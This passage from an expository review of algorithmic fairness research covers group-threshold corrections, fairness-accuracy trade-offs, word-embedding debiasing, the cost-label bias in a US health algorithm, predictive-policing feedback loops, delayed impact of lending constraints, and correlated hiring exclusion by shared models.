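The third approach leaves the model unchanged and adjusts how its scores become decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to reach equalized odds by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. Raising a group's cut-off lowers both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. The designer looks for cut-offs that give all groups the same pair of rates.

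Often no useful pair exists, because the scores are more accurate for one group than for another. The designer then has to randomize some decisions. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 per cent of reliable borrowers in both groups, but also approves 20 per cent of future defaulters in group A and 40 per cent in group B. If the lender has only these yes-or-no predictions, it cannot make them more accurate for group B, so it has to make its decisions about group A less accurate. It could follow the model for a random two-thirds of group A's applicants and approve 80 per cent of the rest at random. Group A's rates would then be 80 and 40 per cent, the same as group B's, which satisfies equalized odds but helps no one in group B.

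Equal opportunity, a weaker metric, avoids the coin-tossing. It requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group, which usually can be achieved with one fixed cut-off per group.

Hardt and colleagues estimated the cost of each rule using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a lender would profit from any applicant with at least an 82 per cent chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under each rule with what it could earn by setting each racial group's cut-off solely to maximise profit.

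| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Among people who would not have defaulted, black people were much less likely than white or Asian people to qualify under a single cut-off. Hardt and colleagues saw the cost of correcting this as partly an advantage, because it shifts from borrowers whom the score predicts badly to the lender, which can pay for better information. They advised using the correction only after a company has run out of ways to improve its data.

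Hardt and colleagues also proved that threshold correction cannot take account of why a gap exists. They constructed two hypothetical cases in which scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistics. In one, the best score relies partly on something like the languages an applicant speaks at home, which reveals ethnicity and looks like profiling. In the other, it relies only on wealth, which directly affects repayment and is unequally distributed between groups. No test that uses only scores, groups and outcomes can distinguish the two cases, and a threshold correction will treat them identically.

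### Which method works best

Hundreds of later papers proposed more sophisticated methods that supposedly improved on group cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested this in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* by training 11,000 models, most of them on US census data, to predict outcomes such as a person's income or health insurance coverage. They found two flaws in earlier comparisons. Researchers had usually required the cut-off method to equalize error rates exactly while allowing the newer methods a small gap, and the newer methods had sometimes started from a better underlying model.

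To compare the models fairly, Cruz and Hardt reversed the corrections by resetting each finished model's group cut-offs to maximise accuracy alone, even if the model had been trained for fairness. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and applied group cut-offs of varying strictness to it. At every size of gap between groups, this model matched or beat all the others in accuracy. Among the other methods, constrained training did better than altering the data, though one popular version took about ten times as long as ordinary training.

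The comparison covered two data methods and three training methods, but neither reweighing nor adversarial debiasing. It also left out images and text. For data in tables, which includes most credit, hiring and benefits records, the results mean that anyone proposing a more complicated method needs to show that it works better. Cruz and Hardt explicitly took no position on whether error rates should be equal.

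### How much accuracy fairness costs

A fairness constraint can only narrow the choice of models, so in theory it never improves the best achievable accuracy. In practice, the loss of accuracy may still be small. Kamiran and Calders worked out that if a program gives only yes-or-no answers, accuracy falls in direct proportion to the amount of demographic disparity removed. If it gives scores, the first reductions in disparity lower accuracy only slightly, because they change decisions only for people near the cut-off, whose predictions were the least certain.

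*Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2021) studied programmes that use predictions to allocate limited help in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, and found that reducing disparities barely reduced accuracy. In the credit-score results, by contrast, the hypothetical lender lost 7 per cent of its profit under one metric and 20 per cent under a slightly stricter one. How much accuracy or profit is lost depends heavily on the metric and on how much better the scores work for some groups than for others.

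Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how much debiasing harms a model. Researchers usually test a corrected model on uncorrected records, so if those records contain prejudiced decisions, the model is marked wrong for each prejudice it no longer reproduces. Franglen judged his program at St George's by how often it agreed with the admissions panel, so it would have scored worse without its penalties for race and sex.

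Models that are about equally accurate can treat groups quite differently. A developer can therefore train many versions of a model with different settings or input variables, discard those that predict noticeably worse, and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups from the rest. This is a way to search for the kind of less discriminatory alternative that Title VII plaintiffs may point to. Cruz and Hardt trained 50 versions of each algorithm partly because earlier work had shown that changing the settings alone produces a wide range of fairness results. Some of their fairness-constrained models predicted better on new data than the unconstrained ones, possibly because they had used much more computing power.

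Such a search has a practical advantage over group cut-offs because the chosen model can apply the same rule to everyone. But the developer has to check that model on fresh data, since the best of many candidates may have a small gap partly by luck. The impossibility results also still apply to any model the search finds.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

The best-known demonstration that debiasing can succeed on its own metric but leave much of the bias in place comes from research on word embeddings. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Subtracting one vector from another captures some relationships between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" is roughly the same as "king" minus "queen".

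Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found the stereotype in their title in an embedding that Google had trained on news articles. They calculated the differences between ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and extracted the main direction that the differences had in common. They called this the gender direction, g. The correction then removes from every supposedly neutral word w the part that lies along g:

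w′ = w − (w · g)g

The method then rescales the result to its original length. A second step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" is equally close to both. Somebody has to decide which words are gendered by definition and should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues picked 218 from dictionary definitions and used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases.

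To test the correction, they generated 150 analogies for "she" and "he" and asked American crowd-workers to rate them. Most raters considered 19 per cent of the analogies stereotyped before the correction and 6 per cent after it. For "he is to doctor as she is to", the original embedding returned "nurse" and the corrected one returned "physician". Scores on standard tests of the embedding's quality hardly changed.

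Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias might also exist between neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" had female associations. The correction seemed to help in this example, but they had no reliable way to measure its effect in general.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender bias remained in this embedding and in another by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, who had changed the training itself so that most gender information ended up in one number that users could delete. In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, according to the uncorrected vectors, and had an algorithm sort the corrected vectors into two clusters without any information about gender. In the second, they took the 5,000 most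 biased words, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each had originally leaned towards, and tested it on the other 4,000. Random guessing would be right about half the time in either experiment.

| | Bolukbasi, uncorrected | Bolukbasi, corrected | Zhao, uncorrected | Zhao, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match original gender bias | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
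| Classifier predicts original gender bias | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The bias survived because the correction barely changed the distances between neutral words. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The gender direction was a good way to detect bias, so removing it mostly made the bias harder to detect.

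Gonen and Goldberg tested the most strongly biased words, whose bias was easiest to recover. They did not test a product that makes decisions about people, so their warning that a CV-screening program could learn to favour men from such vectors is a prediction. They also expected adversarial debiasing of embeddings to have the same weakness, because it used the same definition of bias, but they did not check. Still, their experiments are strong evidence that a good score on the metric does not prove the information is gone.

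### Groups that averages hide

A similar problem arises when a model treats whole groups equally but not the smaller groups within them. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women. A program approves every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It satisfies demographic parity by race and by sex because it approves half of each race and half of each sex, yet it rejects every black woman.

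The obvious answer is to check the combinations too, but their number grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no traits already define more than a million. Nor can a designer demand equality for every conceivable subgroup, because the people a model gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, and limit the size of each one's disadvantage:

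(subgroup's share of the population) × (gap between its rate and the overall rate) ≤ γ

Multiplying by subgroup size keeps random variation in tiny subgroups from dominating the result, but it also permits serious harm to small minorities. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup that makes up 2 per cent of the population could have an approval rate 50 percentage points below the average and still meet the standard.

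Kearns and colleagues proved that even checking a model against this standard is computationally hard in the worst case. Their practical method sets up constrained training as a game. An Auditor looks for the subgroup with the worst violation, a Learner retrains the model with a penalty for that violation, and the two repeat these steps. They tested the method on data from 1,994 American communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. It protected any subgroup that a simple formula could define from 18 mostly racial characteristics. The method reduced the subgroup gaps and its predictions were still useful, but they measured both results on the training data.

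Standard debiasing methods do not, by default, protect subgroups defined by more than one trait. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarizes experiments from 2019 in which reweighing, adversarial debiasing and output correction often equalized results across the main groups but left substantial gaps between combinations of those groups. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, point out that most fairness measures still handle only one protected trait at a time, usually with just two values.

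National averages can also hide gaps within states. In *Can We Trust Fair-AI?* (2023), Ruggieri, Alvarez and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then set a separate cut-off for each racial group nationwide. The average gap between each group's true positive rate and the overall rate fell from 0.258 to 0.119, but the effect varied greatly between states. In Connecticut, the correction turned an advantage for Asian people into a disadvantage. In Idaho, people in the census category "other race" went from well below the average rate to well above it. Accuracy fell by as much as 10 per cent in some states.

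Some of these swings may be noise, since a few of the groups are very small. Setting separate cut-offs for five clusters of states with similar populations reduced the average gap a little further, to 0.105, and lost less accuracy. A company that corrects a model on national data should therefore check the model again wherever it plans to use it.

### What practitioners needed

Most research on debiasing starts with a fixed dataset that includes everyone's race or sex. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, found that companies rarely work under those conditions. They conducted 35 interviews with people who build commercial machine-learning products and surveyed 267 more. Many teams had no data on their users' race or sex, so they could not measure bias with the standard metrics, let alone correct it. Practitioners who did find a problem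 often wanted to collect better data, and they asked for help with that more than for new algorithms. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, report that fairness remains secondary in software practice, often behind accuracy and performance.

Better data addresses the cause of some gaps between groups, as it probably did for the face-analysis products that improved after *Gender Shades*, but collecting it creates other problems. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* gives the example of a collection of diverse face photographs that IBM released in 2018 so that researchers could check their models for bias. IBM had taken the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr without appropriate consent from the people in them. IBM was sued under an Illinois privacy law, as were Microsoft and Google, which had used the collection. IBM withdrew it,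 while older Flickr collections that were not designed with fairness in mind stayed online. The essay also warns that another debiasing method, setting different thresholds for different groups, may be legally suspect in the United States.

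## How labels, feedback loops and shared models create inequality

A model can pass a fairness test and still leave a group worse off. The outcome it predicts may be a poor proxy for what matters, or its decisions may distort the records used to retrain it. If many organisations use the same model, a person it rejects may also have nowhere else to apply.

### A health algorithm that predicted costs

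American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use an algorithm to find candidates. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. Unlike most outside auditors, they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records.

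The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, so black patients had to be sicker to get the same offer of help. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

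The algorithm did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and it did this about equally well for both groups. Among the 5 per cent of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for black patients and $34,059 for white patients. Let R be the score, C the cost and H the number of chronic conditions, and let E[C | R, black] mean the average cost for black patients with a given score. The findings were then:

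E[C | R, black] ≈ E[C | R, white]

E[H | R, black] > E[H | R, white]

The first line is a form of calibration, so an auditor with only the cost data would have found little wrong. The bias appears in the second line, which requires a separate measure of health.

Both findings can be true because the health system spent less on black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The system spent less on surgery and specialists for them, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance does not explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, as well as doctors' attitudes and black patients' lower trust in the health system. They cite a trial in which black patients accepted more preventive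 care when randomly assigned a black doctor.

### The effect of changing the label

A model's label is the outcome it learns to predict. To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
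|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of black patients in the top group. The change made the model better at finding ill patients, though worse at finding expensive ones.

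The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the share of black patients from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result indicates how large the gap was, but none of the new models raised the share nearly that much.

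Doctors had the final say on many patients, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 per cent. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within each band of scores would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. It found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that label biases "are fixable",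 although the company had not yet released a product with the change.

Changing the label is a technical remedy, but choosing a better one takes medical knowledge and a decision about what the programme is for. Cost was a defensible choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted costs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes AEquity, a tool that can help choose a label. In a test with 1,024 patients, it compared the three labels in the table and identified the one that minimised the bias. People still have to propose the candidate labels and collect the data for them.

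Changing the label also does not close the gap in spending. That would require changes in how black patients get care and how doctors treat them, which is why the sociologist Ruha Benjamin read the case as evidence of structural racism.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

A hospital has records of illness that it can use instead of costs. Police forces have no equivalent record of crime. Tools such as COMPAS therefore rely on arrests, which depend on police activity as well as on behaviour:

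P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence)

Suppose 10 per cent of people in each of two neighbourhoods use illegal drugs. Police arrest one user in five in the first neighbourhood and one in ten in the second, so the arrest rates are 2 per cent and 1 per cent. A model that estimated the chance of arrest perfectly would give people in the first neighbourhood twice the risk score. It would be calibrated for arrests, and no fairness metric computed from arrests could show that drug use was the same in both places.

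Extra information can make this worse. In the example, adding a person's neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest but makes them a less accurate measure of drug use. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the health algorithm to examine how the choice of inputs matters when the label is flawed. The usual advice to give a model as much data as possible depends on the label being sound.

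Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) applies terms from the social sciences to this problem. A construct is something that nobody can observe directly, such as health need or criminality. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and it has construct validity if it captures the intended construct. Medical cost is highly reliable, because insurers record every payment, but it is not a valid measure of need when some patients have less access to care.

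Whether an ordinary validity check would have caught the problem depends on which comparison it makes. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the health algorithm would have passed a conventional check, since cost is a good measure of how much care people use. That is probably true of a check against later use of care. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias through a different validity check, comparing scores with illness separately for each race.

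### Predictive policing in Oakland

A flawed label does more damage when a model's own decisions help produce later labels. Predictive policing software, which uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, is the standard example. Officers find crimes where they patrol, and those crimes enter the records that guide later patrols.

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, had published in a journal. The algorithm treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes, which make aftershocks nearby more likely. It estimates the crime rate in area r at time t as:

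λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and the sum adds a contribution for each earlier crime recorded there at time tᵢ. θ sets the size of each contribution, and ω sets how fast it fades.

Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016) judges the algorithm's choices against an estimate of crime that did not come from the police. It combines a synthetic population matching the demographics of Oakland, California, with a 2011 national health survey to estimate how many people in each part of the city used drugs. The estimated rate was fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of largely non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in the areas outside them.

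Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, even though the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. They wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime". The algorithm was reproducing the pattern in the records, with no feedback involved.

In a second simulation, they assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and they fed the extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. This shows how a feedback loop could work, but the 20 per cent figure was not a measurement of what patrols find.

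The study has other limits. *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), from the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked, clarifies that the data, which the article had described more simply, were a version of the police department's crime reports. The Markup (2021), a newsroom that investigates technology, notes that the study did not examine any predictions PredPol had made for a police force. Few independent researchers had been able to, because vendors kept their data private. PredPol's main defence was that its algorithm used no data on race, but location can be a proxy for race.

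### How patrols can concentrate in one district

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a model from probability theory. One officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains balls of two colours, one for each district, and the mix represents the department's current belief about where crime happens. Each day follows the same steps:

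1. Someone draws a ball at random, and the officer patrols the matching district.
2. The ball goes back into the urn.
3. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too.

If the officer has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and an 11 per cent chance in B, then B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. But crimes can enter the urn only from the district that the officer visits. With n_A and n_B balls in the urn and crime rates λ_A and λ_B, the chance that the next new ball belongs to B is:

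n_B λ_B / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

When B has the higher crime rate, this is always greater than B's current share of the urn.

| B's share of the urn | Chance that the next new ball is B's |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 81.5% |
| 95% | 95.4% |

B's share therefore tends to keep rising after it passes the correct figure, and Ensign and colleagues proved that it eventually approaches 100 per cent. If the crime rates are equal, the share settles at a random level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and the luck of the early draws, so the department never learns that the rates are equal.

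The proof is about the very long run. If the two districts start with equal numbers of balls and old balls never leave, B's share of the urn reaches 90 per cent only after the total number of balls has grown by a factor of billions. The drift is faster when crime rates differ more or when the department discards old records, as PredPol's software does. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days in two Oakland districts, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1 per cent chance of being removed after every round. The busier district should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols, but the simulation converged on sending every patrol there.

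Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose reports don't depend on where officers patrol. Adding these reports weakens the loop without removing it. For the districts with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the paper's formula gives B a share of 53.6 per cent instead of the correct 52.4 when reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight. A runaway loop is mainly a danger for offences that police discover themselves, such as drug use, and less of a danger for burglaries that victims report.

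### Filtering the data and its limits

Ensign and colleagues also proposed a technical remedy that does not require access to the software's code. The police leave some of the crimes that patrols discover out of the software's data, and they leave out a larger share in the places they patrol most. Suppose A and B have equal crime rates, but A gets 90 per cent of patrols and B gets 10 per cent. Officers will find nine times as many crimes in A. If the department drops 90 per cent of A's discoveries and 10 per cent of B's, it keeps the same number from each. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, this filter moved the predictions close to the correct rates, although they remained noisy.

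The filter corrects for how often officers visit a district but not for what they do there. It relies on officers finding crime, and residents reporting it, at the true rate. If officers stop more people in one district or residents of another distrust the police, the filtered data will still be wrong. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work in those cases.

Other remedies are policy changes, such as limiting predictive patrols to crimes that victims usually report, changing how officers treat minor offences, or abandoning the software. Abandoning the software might not end the loop, because human analysts often used the same records to allocate patrols. Lum and Isaac worried that software would make the old pattern harder to challenge, because a police chief could no longer be expected to justify it personally.

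Similar loops can occur wherever a decision determines what an organisation later learns. An employer finds out how well someone works only after hiring them, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

### Fairness constraints that leave a group worse off

Decisions can also change the people they concern, so a correction that looks fair today may do harm later. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied this in lending. A loan helps a borrower who repays it and damages the credit of one who defaults. In their simulation, repayment raises a credit score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150. For someone with a probability ρ of repaying, the average change is:

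Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

This is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even at ρ = 0.8. It will therefore turn away people with a repayment probability between 67 and 80 per cent, although a loan would raise their scores on average.

The average change for a whole group is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the proportion of those people who get loans, and Δ(x) is the average change in their scores. As the bank lends to people with lower scores, Δμ rises until the bank reaches borrowers who have a two-thirds chance of repaying, then falls and eventually becomes negative. Liu and colleagues call this the outcome curve. A fairness constraint that makes the bank lend more can move a disadvantaged group towards the peak or far beyond it.

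They applied the model to black and white borrowers in the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues had used. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity and lending purely for profit did not. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank was so cautious that even demographic parity did not lead it to lend too much.

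Group size is part of the explanation. Black borrowers made up 18 per cent of the simulated population. The bank would lose a lot of money if it satisfied demographic parity by refusing profitable white borrowers, so making many risky loans to the smaller group would be cheaper.

No fairness constraint is best in every case. Liu and colleagues proved that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how scores are distributed. Equal opportunity can even lead a bank to lend less to a disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. The case for a constraint is stronger if the bank underestimates the group's ability to repay, because it then lends too little without one. Their model leaves out some of the harm of refusal, since it keeps a rejected applicant's score the same on average.

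The bank could instead aim for the later outcome directly, by choosing the lending policy that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores within a set limit on lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) builds limits on later harm into a model's training. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, describes methods that estimate the delayed effect of each decision and use it as a reward signal for the model. All these approaches need a good estimate of how decisions affect people, which is hard to obtain for anyone the lender has always turned away.

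How much harm a default does also depends partly on human choices. Lenders could offer struggling borrowers more time or easier terms, and credit-scoring companies could reduce the penalty for a missed payment. Either change would make it safer to lend to people banks now refuse, without altering the model's predictions.

### Many employers, one model

Suppose the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer rejects half of them. If the employers' decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same half of the applicants. Each employer's rejection rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any single employer would find no difference.

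Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of growing one crop that a single disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that a shared model can make hiring worse overall even when it is more accurate than the separate judgements it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking with the same mistakes. The firm that chooses second then has to hire the next person on that list. If it used its own staff, it would have an independent ranking and might find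 a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

The result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Under this condition, the firm that chooses second prefers an independent ranking to an equally accurate shared one. Second, a firm must do better when its rival ranks candidates less accurately, since the rival is then less likely to take the best person.

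Suppose the algorithm is just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it would do equally well with the algorithm or its own staff. When both firms use the algorithm, each does as well as it would by relying on its staff against a rival with the algorithm. By the second condition, a firm relying on its staff does better when its rival does the same, so both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. Yet if the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, so both adopt it.

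The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and one common assumption about errors, the total quality of the people hired is about 4 per cent lower when both firms use the same algorithm than when both use their staff. In an example with three firms, the average quality of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under some other assumptions, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps. Both firms also gain if the algorithm is much better than the staff. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that model.

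These results measure the quality of the people hired, so they do not show whether monoculture is fair to the people rejected. Employers could fill their jobs with good workers and still reject the same applicants every time.

### Evidence that models reject the same people

An ordinary audit cannot show how often several systems fail the same person. Given the error rates of the three products in the first *Gender Shades* audit, all three would have failed about 2.5 per cent of darker-skinned women if their mistakes were independent, and 20.8 per cent if their mistakes overlapped as much as possible. To find the true figure, a researcher has to compare the systems' results person by person.

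Separate companies can also make similar mistakes without sharing a model. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) showed that systems with shared training components can give the same people the same results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which firms screened CVs with the same or different language models. Even when the models differed, some applicants were rejected by all of them.

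*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on unequal exclusion. The study tested ten language models from ten organisations, giving each a job vacancy and two realistic applicant profiles and asking which applicant to call for an interview. It varied the name on one profile to suggest a black or white man or woman, and the graduation date to suggest an age below 35 or above 45. The test covered 76 occupations and eight versions of each profile, with 20 trials per version. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them in fewer than half of the trials.

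If ten models each rejected half of the applicants independently, about 1.1 per cent of applicants would receive at least nine rejections. Bone and colleagues found a rate of 5.6 per cent for base models, which have only learned to predict text. The rate rose to 17.3 per cent after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give useful answers.

Much of the increase came from better judgement. Post-trained models gave more weight to how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, so they agreed more often about which candidate was weaker. But post-training also made the models 3.6 percentage points less likely to choose older applicants, a shift that appeared in eight of the ten models. On average, the post-trained models excluded 20.1 per cent of older applicants and 14.5 per cent of younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, sex and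 age, exclusion rates ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent.

The models tended to prefer black applicants and women, so their racial bias did not follow the pattern that earlier studies of human employers would suggest. Bone and colleagues contrast their results with a large experiment on American employers, in which discrimination against black applicants varied greatly from firm to firm. An applicant who meets one prejudiced employer can try another, but this helps older applicants much less if most employers' models are biased against them.

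The experiment used fairly small open models, short profiles instead of full CVs, and the same instructions for every model. Real employers may set up their systems differently, which could reduce the overlap. The results show that models from different companies can share a bias, but not how many people have lost work because of it.

Correlated errors also occur outside hiring. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests that overlapping training data and similar post-training and designs may be responsible. Some correlation would arise even without these causes, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

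To reduce the overlap, Bone and colleagues suggest that companies build their own post-training data instead of relying on common public sets, and that researchers test sampling methods that produce more varied decisions. Either could make individual decisions less accurate. Buying models from several suppliers may not help much if the models have learned the same preferences.

Other remedies depend on institutions. An employer can fill some interview places through a separate human assessment, which gives applicants a second chance with an assessor who makes different mistakes. But no employer can see how often its rivals reject the same people. Bone and colleagues therefore want central regulators to run standardised audits that compare hiring biases across firms.

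## What happens when a model is put to work in an institution

A model's output usually goes to a person who decides what to do with it. One judge may ignore a risk score that another follows every time, and a welfare office may treat a high score as a reason to search someone's home. Fairness metrics measure the output, so they can miss harm that depends on how people respond to it.

### Where the system ends

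*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) turned this point into a general criticism of fair machine learning. Computer science teaches abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring its surroundings. Fairness researchers usually draw the box around a model and its data. But a defendant wants fair treatment from the court, and the model is only one part of the court. Selbst and colleagues therefore call it a category error to describe a model as fair apart from its social setting.

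"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes five "traps" that follow from drawing the boundary of a system too tightly. One is the framing trap, which means leaving out part of the system that is supposed to be fair. The paper's example is a tool that advises judges on whom to release before trial. Suppose the tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 black defendants and 30 of every 100 white ones, which satisfies demographic parity. If judges release 5 of those 30 black defendants anyway, and 15 of the 30 white ones, the court detains 25 per cent of black defendants and 15 per cent of white defendants, so the parity the vendor guaranteed does not hold for the actual detentions.

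The portability trap is assuming that a tool will work the same way in a new setting. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied French light bulbs and generators that failed in West Africa. The engineers had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how they metered and paid for electricity. Machine learning makes this mistake easy because the same code can predict reoffending, loan defaults or poor job performance, yet even two courts may differ too much to use the same tool.

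The formalism trap is treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. US employment regulators use an "80 per cent rule", under which a hiring practice looks suspicious if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of another. Computer scientists turned the rule into a metric and named it disparate impact, but in law the rule applies only to the first of the three stages of a disparate impact case. Legality also depends on the reason for a decision. A metric that records only who lost a job cannot distinguish firing someone because of race, which is illegal, from firing the same person for poor work, which may be legal.

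The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a tool changes the organisation that adopts it. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners, and found that radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle over who could run them and interpret the images. A risk score could change a court more subtly. It measures how dangerous someone may be, which is relevant to only one of at least seven recognised purposes of punishment. Judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight than rehabilitation, which has no score.

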